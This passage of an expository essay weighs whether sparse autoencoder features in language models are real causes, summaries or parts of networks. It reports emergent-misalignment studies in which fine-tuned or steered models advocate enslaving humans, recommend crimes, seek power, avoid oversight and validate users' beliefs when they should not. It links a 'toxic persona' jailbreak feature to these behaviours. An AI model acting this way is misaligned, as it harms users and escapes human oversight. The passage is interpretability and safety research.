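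This is a realist reading of features. It holds that the language model itself computes with sparse variables and that an SAE recovers them. A feature can then stand behind outputs that have little in common on the surface, as a tumour stands behind a cough and a pain in the chest. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The variables exist. Earlier layers compute many separate quantities, only a few of which are active on any one text, and later layers read them.
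2. Sparsity picks them out. An SAE that has to use few entries will settle on the model's own variables and not on arbitrary mixtures of them.
3. Editing them changes behaviour as their labels predict.

Superposition gives a reason to expect such variables, and a small example shows why sparsity might find them. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model represents "bridge" along (1, 0) and "tax law" along (0, 1). A text about a bridge might give the activation (3, 0). A dictionary with the model's own directions can rebuild this with one entry at a value of 3, for a sparsity penalty of 3. A dictionary with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 is just as accurate but needs both entries at about 2.1 each, for a penalty of about 4.2. Training therefore favours the model's own directions if texts rarely contain both concepts. If every text about bridges were also about tax law,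 a single entry for the mixture would have a lower penalty, and the SAE would learn that entry instead.

The case depends mostly on the premise about editing, because experiments can test it directly. If SAEs found only arbitrary mixtures, it would be surprising for edits to have orderly effects that match the labels. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration of 2024 was an early example, but it concerned a single subject, and a feature needs to have varied effects to look like a cause.

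### The toxic persona experiments

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on a small dataset of insecure code could make it malicious in general. For instance, it would advocate enslaving humans in response to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies trained on correct answers did not become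 misaligned, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself explains the change.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, so the later misconduct could not have shaped the features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can elicit misconduct, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activation. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tested those at a range of strengths. They set each feature to the highest strength that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, then selected the ten with the strongest effects.

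The strongest feature, which the team named the toxic persona feature, was tenth in the original ranking. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activation separated these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

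Steering with this feature raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent. The steered model answered in the style of a comically evil character, and one of its answers expressed a wish for unlimited control over everybody's lives. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them behave better. According to OpenAI, this suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

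These results are better evidence than Golden Gate Claude that a model uses a feature, because the fine-tuned models misbehave without any steering. Wang and colleagues found that the feature's activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any of the aligned models they compared. It rose even when as little as 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still showed no misalignment in tests at that level. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to zero, and retraining of this kind also lowered the feature's activation.

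The team also explained why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the answers in all the bad-advice datasets more probable and those in almost all the correct datasets less probable. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make its training answers more probable, and strengthening the toxic persona feature is one way to do that. It is therefore plausible that training on bad advice strengthens the feature, and that the feature then causes misconduct on subjects the training never mentioned.

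Suppression is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering away from a feature isn't the same as ablating it. Steering subtracts the same multiple of D_i at every token, including those where the feature is inactive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing the model towards the opposite of a toxic persona rather than from removing one that was there.

### One feature, many kinds of misconduct

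Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a broader set of prompts covering eleven kinds of misconduct. The table gives the percentage of bad answers for six of these, along with the overall score. The last two columns are for models trained on obviously wrong answers.

| Behaviour | Original GPT-4o | Steered with toxic persona | Fine-tuned on wrong health advice | Fine-tuned on wrong maths |
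|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 60 | 61 |
| Power-seeking | 0 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 96 | 95 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 88 | 88 |
| Avoiding oversight | 1 | 31 | 17 | 56 |
| Factual incorrectness | 0 | 0 | 84 | 89 |
| Incorrect résumé ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

The upper rows show why one might call the feature a common cause. Moving activations along one direction produced three quite different kinds of misconduct (seeking power, recommending crimes and harming vulnerable users) in a model that had not been trained in any of them. On power-seeking, the steered model matched the fine-tuned ones. In the common cause equation, z_i would be the hidden variable η, and each kind of misconduct would have its own loading.

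The lower rows of the table don't fit a single common cause. Steering with the toxic persona caused no factual errors, although the fine-tuned models made them constantly. A realist can reply that these models had been taught directly to give wrong answers, so the errors are not symptoms of the persona. But although the two fine-tuned models have almost the same overall misalignment, one never ranked résumés incorrectly and the other did so two times in three. If a single variable produced everything in the table, two models with about the same amount of it should behave about equally badly in every row. The feature may be the common cause of some of this misconduct, but probably not all of it. Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They found that no fine-tuned model's pattern matched the effects of any one feature, and several of their other nine features concern sarcasm.

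The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all misaligned behaviour. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on various human-written datasets, the model sometimes gave misaligned answers as it became less coherent, even though the feature was not very active. The team thinks this is a separate phenomenon, which is reasonable because the same behaviour can have different causes. But it means that nobody can identify the cause from the misaligned answers alone.

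A later OpenAI study connected one feature with two separate faults. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, examined a broadly misaligned model and another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they compared good and bad answers to the same prompts using intervention attribution, which estimates from gradients how much less probable an answer would become if the activation's component along D_i were set to its average value. The estimate is large only if the direction affects the answer and is unusually prominent in the activation, so it concerns the directions that contributed to an answer, not all those that could have.

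The same feature ranked first for both faults. It was also the most effective at steering an aligned model towards either one, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to emotionally charged political argument and steering with it produces incendiary answers. This is what we would expect if the two apparently unrelated faults had a common cause. However, their calculation left out the SAE's encoder, so it is evidence about the direction D_i but provides little evidence about whether z_i measures the right quantity.

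### Choosing features by their labels

Wang and colleagues selected features by their steering effects and interpreted them afterwards, which doesn't test whether a label predicts what a feature will do. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the labels to choose features before steering with them. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and looked at the features whose activations had changed most. From these they picked about 30 per model, mainly because their labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or safety.

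About one in five of these features made the model misaligned but left it coherent. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most misaligned of the fine-tuned models. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of most-changed features. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by label.

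The random control rules out the possibility that pushing hard along any recently changed feature makes a model malicious. It also shows that labels carry information about effects. The labels are not very reliable, though, since four in five of the promising features failed to induce misalignment. The size of a feature's rise during fine-tuning also did not predict how well it would steer, which is a problem for a realist who treats that size as a measure of how much the feature contributed.

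### Predicting effects from a model's weights

Most labels summarise the texts on which a feature is active. Such a label may only repeat its examples, just as calling a sleeping pill "sleep-inducing" only repeats what we already know about it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) avoids this by predicting a feature's effect without any text, using only the weights, which are the fixed numbers that a model and its SAE learn in training.

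At its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with a vector for that token. Liu and Deng compare each decoder direction D_i with the same vectors. This gives a list of tokens that the feature should make more probable. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top of the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". Liu and Deng also compare the encoder with the vectors for input tokens to predict which tokens will activate a feature.

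Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. When they compared decoder directions with output tokens, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models and a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B passed. These proportions depend heavily on the cut-offs, and the Gemma figure ranges from a half with looser ones to a tenth with stricter ones. A separate language model given only the token lists agreed with the classification about nine times in ten.

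They then tested the predictions by ablation. For up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers, they set the feature to zero on the text where it was most active, kept the reconstruction error, and measured the change in the score of the token at the top of the feature's list. As a control, they ablated a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 units, while the control's median was never more than about 0.13. A fall of 0.8 in a token's score more than halves its odds relative to any token whose score stays the same.

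This is good evidence that a label can be more than a restatement of examples. The prediction came from the weights, and the test used naturally occurring activations, which avoids the extreme settings that make steering results hard to interpret. But the comparison somewhat favours the semantic features. Liu and Deng tested each one where it was most active, and matched the control for the length of its direction but not for its activation, so ablating the semantic feature may often have removed a larger vector. The residual stream also carries whatever is in an activation forward to the final step. Subtracting a vector that points towards "freezer" will therefore lower the score for "freezer" unless later layers compensate, even if the model never treats that vector as a separate variable.

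Liu and Deng's experiments on attention partly address that weakness. Attention is the mechanism by which a model, while processing one token, looks up information at earlier ones. They used the weights alone to identify features that should strongly affect what the next layer looks for, and others that should attract its attention. In the median pair, ablating features of the first kind changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as ablating the controls, and for the second kind the ratio was at least 9. Later layers evidently respond to these directions in specific ways, as the realist's premise about existing variables requires. Many of the features have no obvious meaning as words, so if they are causes, nobody would find them by reading labels.

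A toxic persona is also a much more abstract concept than "freezer". The tokens that best match the toxic persona's direction are related to killing, attacks and executions. These fit the label, but a reader couldn't predict from them that a model will recommend a Ponzi scheme.

### What the realist reading predicts

If a feature is the common cause of a family of behaviours, removing it should remove the whole family. The results so far are mixed. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, ablated ten features related to misalignment at a single layer in Llama and Qwen models. This reduced misalignment significantly without making the models less coherent, but did not eliminate it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a persona direction from a Qwen2.5 model and roughly halved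 its misalignment rate, which had been 21 per cent. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1 per cent by steering against one feature. But steering against the feature that had been best at causing misalignment in that model did not consistently suppress it, as would be expected if that feature were a simple common cause.

A direction can, however, have the opposite of the effect its name suggests. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, a 2026 paper on directions for personality traits, reports that ablating an "Evil" direction raised misalignment above 40 per cent, while amplifying the personality directions it studied reduced misalignment to below 3 per cent. These directions did not come from an SAE, so the result doesn't refute a claim about any sparse feature.

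When ablating a feature only partly removes a behaviour, a realist can say that the model carries the same variable in other layers, or that the dictionary has split it among several features. Either could be true, but then removing all the copies or fragments should eliminate the behaviour. Without that prediction, no failed ablation could count against the theory. Some features may also act by suppressing a behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that becomes less active in misaligned models.

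The common cause model also predicts local independence, which means that the behaviours should be unrelated at any fixed value of z_i. An experimenter could set z_i to one value across many fine-tuned models and check whether those that seek more power still recommend more crimes. If they do, the behaviours have another common cause or affect one another. This test is much easier here than in psychiatry, where nobody can hold depression fixed. The toxic persona experiments don't test local independence, because they measured how often each behaviour occurred under steering, not whether the behaviours remained associated at a fixed value of the feature.

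Finally, if the variable belongs to the language model, other dictionaries for the same model should recover it. Arditi and Chen found features for evil personas, sarcasm and manipulation that resemble OpenAI's, using different models, much smaller dictionaries and a different way of ranking features. That makes it unlikely that the toxic persona is an artefact of one SAE, but similar features in different models are not the same feature. Three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment for Vetter and colleagues had already appeared on Arditi and Chen's list, but both teams used the same SAEs, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the SAEs were different.

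A stricter test is to train several SAEs on one layer of one model. Arditi and Chen did this with four SAEs for Llama, varying the mix of training text. In an initial analysis, the SAEs trained on ordinary text yielded far fewer features related to misalignment than those trained on chats. Realists can say that the missing features were in the model but the SAEs failed to capture them. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, since their SAE was trained only on ordinary text and still captured the toxic persona, but it had 16 times as many features as Arditi and Chen's SAEs and about 200 times as much training data.

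## The case that features are summaries, and when a summary is also a cause

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that the model computes with sparse features. On the summary reading, a feature is just a composite, like socioeconomic status, which combines income and education. SAE training selects composites that compress the model's activations well, and researchers then focus on those activated by texts with something obvious in common. A composite can meet both requirements even if later layers never use it. Disagreement between two dictionaries for the same model is then no more troubling than two economists weighting income and education differently.

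A feature could describe a model well without being one of the model's variables. Imagine a model that draws any animal a user names. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the fifty numbers might well learn a "giraffe" feature, because users ask for one animal at a time and one active feature for giraffes has a lower sparsity penalty than fifty for their measurements. The feature would be active whenever the model drew a giraffe, and steering with it would produce giraffes, because its direction moves all fifty numbers towards a giraffe's. But the later layers use only the measurements, and they would also draw a unicorn if someone set the numbers to match one.

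A realist can answer that a language model does thousands of different jobs but only a few at a time. A dictionary of limited size can't hold an entry for every combination of measurements in every job, so training may instead produce entries for the measurements themselves. Either outcome is possible, and the outcome could differ from one subject to the next.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some plans for AI safety depend on the strong feature hypothesis, the hypothesis that everything a model computes with is a direction and that every direction has one meaning a person can grasp. If it is true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely, and researchers could check each entry for danger. The hypothesis goes far beyond the claim that some features are causes. One can reject it and still believe that models represent many things as directions, in superposition. The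 dispute is over whether models represent everything this way and whether each direction has a single meaning.

That assumption is doubtful even for ordinary concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and facts about dogs don't determine whether a model should have one direction for them or two hundred. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough entries may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This halves the number of active entries per input but hides the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately. At the extreme, an SAE could have one entry for every activation in its training data, which would reproduce those activations perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

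The realist's best reply is that fuzzy boundaries don't make something unreal. Nobody can say exactly where a hill ends, but hills still affect the weather. The example of the coloured shapes also assumes realism, as does any complaint that a dictionary makes mistakes.

Some variables may have no meaning that example texts could reveal. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model has variables like this, a researcher who reads the texts that activate them will either find no pattern or see one that isn't there. A feature's role may also depend on the computation it takes part in. It might track whether a noun is singular or plural in one grammatical construction, while the texts that activate it most strongly suggest something narrower. A realist can accept all of this, because a counter is still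 a cause. The argument weakens the label claim and the practice of judging features by reading examples. Liu and Deng had already found features with specific effects on attention but no obvious meaning as words.

The step from "many" to "everything" is harder to defend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* distinguishes explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones. A system has information tacitly if it behaves appropriately without storing that information as a separate item. A chess player may picture the board, but if choosing a move from that picture required consulting another picture, and so on, the player would never move. Some process eventually has to produce the move without looking anything up. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may prefer a move without recording a reason, and bacteria reproduce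 effectively without representing reproduction as a goal. If deception in a language model were the joint result of many small habits, a complete list of the model's features might have no entry for deception.

A realist can reply that a language model produces each token with a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier ones have computed. Whatever makes the model deceive a user must therefore be present in its activations in some form. That form need not be a single direction, so the argument supports the view that models have internal variables but doesn't show that a dictionary of features lists them all.

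That is enough for most of the experiments on personas, because a researcher can find one dangerous variable without finding the rest. The case against the strong hypothesis therefore doesn't count against the toxic persona feature, but it is a reason not to certify a model as safe just because its dictionary has no dangerous entries.

### Features that look like reasoning

Language models now often write out intermediate steps before answering, and several teams have reported SAE features for this kind of reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it.

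They chose candidate features in the usual way, by comparing activations on reasoning and ordinary text. For six open models, they took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning, one of them on hard mathematics problems, and 1,000 from a general collection of web text. They cut the texts into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average for reasoning and the average for ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The top 100 features in each setting averaged between 0.6 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text. However, for the same layer of the same model, the lists from the two reasoning collections had only about 11 to 32 features in common, which is surprising if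 they contain features for reasoning in general.

For each feature, the team next inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into ordinary passages. The simplest version added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or substituted them for random words. Other versions used short sequences of tokens, or included the words that normally precede them. Depending on the setting, between 43 and 90 per cent of the candidate features became more active under at least one of these treatments.

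That range overstates the effect because it includes features with a Cohen's d as low as 0.2 and counts each feature's best result across all the treatments. The share of features with a large effect ranged from 1 to 66 per cent. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the inserted tokens raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to their average of 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a few very active features account for much of the match.

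For the features that had passed this test, the team used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated each feature, then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A passage counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search for three of each could run for up to ten rounds but typically took two. Many features turned out to respond to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a textbook. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 tested in three other models.

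Ma and colleagues set a demanding test. A feature had to ignore every stylistic imitation of reasoning and respond to reasoning however it was paraphrased, and few detectors of anything would withstand repeated attempts to fool them. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then made the final judgement on the same features. It would help to know how a widely accepted feature, such as one for a particular language, fares under the same procedure. Even so, a label that fails after two rounds overstated what the feature detects. The team limits its conclusion to single features, and allows that reasoning may be spread across many of them or that one feature may respond to both a word and the reasoning around it.

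They also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three candidates, at twice the feature's highest recorded activation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7 per cent to 20 and 10 with two features and did not change with the third. The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is true of the third feature at most. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing should score about 25 per cent. A score of 13.6 suggests that steering often prevented the model from giving a usable answer, which would reveal little about its reasoning.

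An improvement in accuracy would not have settled the question either, because a feature could change how the model reasons by changing a word it writes, without representing any reasoning. For example, amplifying a feature that detects the word "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" tends to go back over its work.

### Why sparse codes favour cheap cues

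Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how an SAE could end up with the word and lose the process. They write the activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a v_1 + b g

Here v_1 is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It has an average squared length of one and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The dictionary is perfect, meaning it contains all k directions, at right angles to one another.

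The sparse code z minimises the squared error plus λ Σ_i |z_i|. With directions at right angles, one can solve for each entry separately. The solution moves each entry towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that to begin with. The cue therefore keeps a value of a − λ/2. The entries for g have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows, so in a large space nearly all of them fall below the cut-off. The average squared length of what survives is at most

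b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

If a = b = 1, λ = 0.2 and there are 900 directions for g, the cue and the varying part contribute equally to the activation. The code keeps the cue at 0.9, but a typical entry for the varying part is 0.033, well below the cut-off of 0.1. Here u is 3, so the code retains less than 0.3 per cent of the varying part's squared length, and the rest goes into the reconstruction error. TopK SAEs can likewise capture only a small share of the varying part unless they allow very many active entries.

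The dictionary in the theorem is perfect, so the loss comes entirely from requiring sparsity. But the set-up also assumes that pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common. If they also shared a fixed direction that tracked reasoning, the theorem would imply that the SAE keeps that direction just as well as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE would miss a process that is spread out and variable, but not whether reasoning is such a process. The counterexamples are better evidence on that question.

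### Summaries that cause things

Something can be both a summary and a cause, though the dispute so far has treated these as alternatives. The temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules, because it is proportional to their average kinetic energy. A rise in temperature also causes a sealed can to burst in a fire. Temperature does not have to be something separate from the molecules to cause this.

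Dennett defended a general version of this view in *Real Patterns* (1991). One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reproduce their shape one step further along a diagonal, and so appear to travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who tracks them can predict the grid with much less work than someone who updates every cell. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list.

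Sparse features probably meet that standard, since SAE training rewards short descriptions. But it is a low standard for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The standard is also too low for a cause, as the history of cholesterol research shows.

### The effect of total cholesterol

Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how they tested this with diets that changed the total. More cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others, because the diets had changed the two main types of cholesterol in different proportions. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it.

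Suppose, with invented numbers, that

risk = 2L − H and total = L + H

where L is the amount of LDL and H the amount of HDL. Raising the total by 10 through L adds 20 to the risk. Raising it by 10 through H subtracts 10. If a third of the increase comes from L and the rest from H, the risk stays the same. "The effect of total cholesterol on risk" therefore has no value until someone specifies how to raise the total.

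Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse a similar example with probabilities. Each type of cholesterol is low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one type is high. Setting the total to medium gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease if HDL is high, and 0.8 if LDL is. They point out that a randomised trial would give a single number for the effect of total cholesterol and would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on the total could have given the opposite result. Reversing the causal arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease does not help either. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), there may be no correct causal diagram that contains only these two variables, even though they are correlated.

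Suppose risk = αL + βH. Replacing one unit of H with one unit of L changes the risk by α − β but leaves the total, L + H, unchanged. The total therefore has a definite effect on risk only if α = β. In that case risk = α × total, and the split between L and H doesn't matter. In general, a composite is a cause of an outcome only if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on that outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*.

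A composite can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example, in which a medium total cholesterol leads to a 0.3 probability of heart disease no matter how it is reached. In this version, total cholesterol is a cause of heart disease, but its effect on a disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous.

Temperature is a summary that also counts as a cause of pressure. A vast number of arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and in a given container nearly all of them produce the same pressure. The exceptions, such as an arrangement in which every molecule is flying towards the same wall, are so improbable that we can ignore them. For practical purposes, a summary can therefore count as a cause if the likely ways of setting it to a given value have nearly the same effect.

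Researchers can still use a composite that fails if they treat its effect as an average over the ways of setting it, as Xia and Bareinboim propose. In their example, there are two types of cheap insurance plan, one with a 90 per cent chance of paying a claim and the other with a 10 per cent chance. The better type makes up four in five of one company's cheap plans and one in five of a second company's, so a cheap plan pays 74 per cent of the time at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. Both averages are correct, but each applies only to that company's customers.

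Another option is to restrict the ways of setting the composite. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) notes that total cholesterol predicts the results of interventions better if doctors prescribe only a few diets with similar effects on the two types. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which actions are available. If X_1 affects Y_1 and Y_2 affects X_2, someone who can change only X_1 will find that the average of the Xs affects the average of the Ys, while someone who can change only Y_2 will find that the effect runs from the Ys to the Xs.

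### A feature made of several neurons

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a feature's value is z = n_1 + n_2, where n_1 and n_2 are the activations of two neurons, and a later layer computes a score for refusing a request as 3n_1, ignoring the second neuron. If an experimenter steers the model by raising both neurons by 1, z always rises by 2 and the score by 3, so z appears to control refusal. But a text can also raise z by 2 by raising only n_2, which leaves the score unchanged, or only n_1, which raises the score by 6.

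If the later layer computed 1.5(n_1 + n_2) instead, all three changes would add 3. The feature would then cause refusal the way temperature causes pressure, even though it is only the sum of two neurons. This would be true even though the encoder calculates z and the model does not.

Steering cannot distinguish these two cases because it always raises the feature along the same decoder direction, like a cholesterol trial that uses only one drug. To apply the test, a researcher would have to raise z by the same amount in several ways that occur on ordinary text, and compare the effects. This is difficult because two texts that activate a feature for different reasons also differ in many other ways that may independently affect the output. The researcher has to hold those other variables fixed, which requires some idea of what they are.

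Ma and colleagues found that the same feature can activate on a passage of real reasoning and on an ordinary passage with "wait" dropped into it. They measured only the activation, so a good first test would be whether the feature also has the same influence on what the model writes next in both passages. Earlier experiments already offer a rough comparison, since steering and fine-tuning both raised the toxic persona feature but only fine-tuning led to factual errors. We would expect this difference if the feature were an ambiguous composite, although fine-tuning also changes much else in the model.

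### Causal abstraction

The test for composites is part of a formal theory called causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a neural network to implement an algorithm. The definition needs two maps. The map τ (tau) translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

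τ(outcome of the network under intervention i) = outcome of the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the outcome gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. If two interventions on the network translate into the same intervention on the algorithm, their outcomes must also translate into the same outcome, which is the condition that total cholesterol fails.

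Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B_1), computes whether the second pair matches (B_2), and then compares B_1 with B_2. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does this with two neurons for each pair. If x_1 and x_2 are the two objects in a pair, coded as 0 or 1, the neurons are

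p = max(0, x_1 − x_2) and q = max(0, x_2 − x_1)

Neurons p and q are both 0 if the objects match. If the objects differ, one neuron is 1 and the other is 0, and the order of the objects determines which is 1. "Different" therefore corresponds to two states of the network. Everything later in the network depends only on p + q, so both states have the same effects. B_1 is a summary of the two neurons and also a cause of the answer.

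Trained networks are rarely organised this neatly. In a network that had learned this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the space of activations. They test such a match with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, replace the part that supposedly holds B_1 with the value it takes on another input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

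### Matching any algorithm to any network

The weakness of this definition is that someone has to choose the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, essentially every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. Under these assumptions, each state identifies the input it came from, and some state always produces the answer the algorithm requires, so a sufficiently complicated translation can match the network's states to the algorithm's.

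Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and has one of them give something to the other, and the model must complete it with the recipient's name. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. They also matched it, less accurately, to two small Pythia models that failed the task even after training. In these cases the translation must have supplied the ability that the model lacked.

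The natural reply is to restrict which maps can serve as the translation. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match in the largest model they tested was close to perfect only after full training, and it improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. But they found no principled reason to prefer linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Restricting the maps may hide variables that the network stores non-linearly, but without the restriction a match is almost guaranteed. They call this a dilemma and recommend settling it case by case.

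Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that implementing an algorithm, in this minimal sense, is not enough to explain behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, because the variable for "these two match" does not depend on what the objects are. A translation fitted to one set of inputs need not work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, since a flexible translation failed when they tested it on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training data.

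An SAE is a restricted translation. Its encoder is close to linear, and its training does not involve the algorithm that researchers later hope to find, so they cannot fit it to that algorithm as Sutter and colleagues fitted theirs. But researchers can still pick one feature out of millions and word its label after seeing what it does, so they need to test the feature on texts and outcomes that they did not use to choose the feature or its label.

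## The case that behaviour comes from many interacting parts

A feature could pass all of these tests and still contribute only a little to the behaviour. According to the network reading, no single variable produces a behaviour such as refusing or deceiving. Many parts of the model excite and inhibit one another, and the behaviour appears when the balance between them shifts far enough in one direction. Network theorists think of depression in a similar way, as a state that insomnia, fatigue and worry maintain between them. If language models work the same way, researchers will not find a single deception feature, just as they have not found a single biological cause of depression.

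This reading has two versions, which differ over what the parts are. In one, the parts are sparse features, so features are causes, but no single feature accounts for a whole behaviour. In the other, the parts are the model's own neurons, and researchers don't need SAEs.

### Features as nodes in a circuit

A circuit is a diagram of the parts of a model that matter for one task, with arrows showing how they affect one another. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits out of SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used SAEs for the components of every layer in two small models and treated each feature value and each reconstruction error as a node in the diagram.

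One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is" to "are". Let m be log P(are) − log P(is), which measures the preference for the plural. The effect of a node a is the change in m when an experimenter sets a to the value it takes on "The teachers" and leaves the rest of the input alone:

effect of a = m(The teacher | do(a = value on "The teachers")) − m(The teacher)

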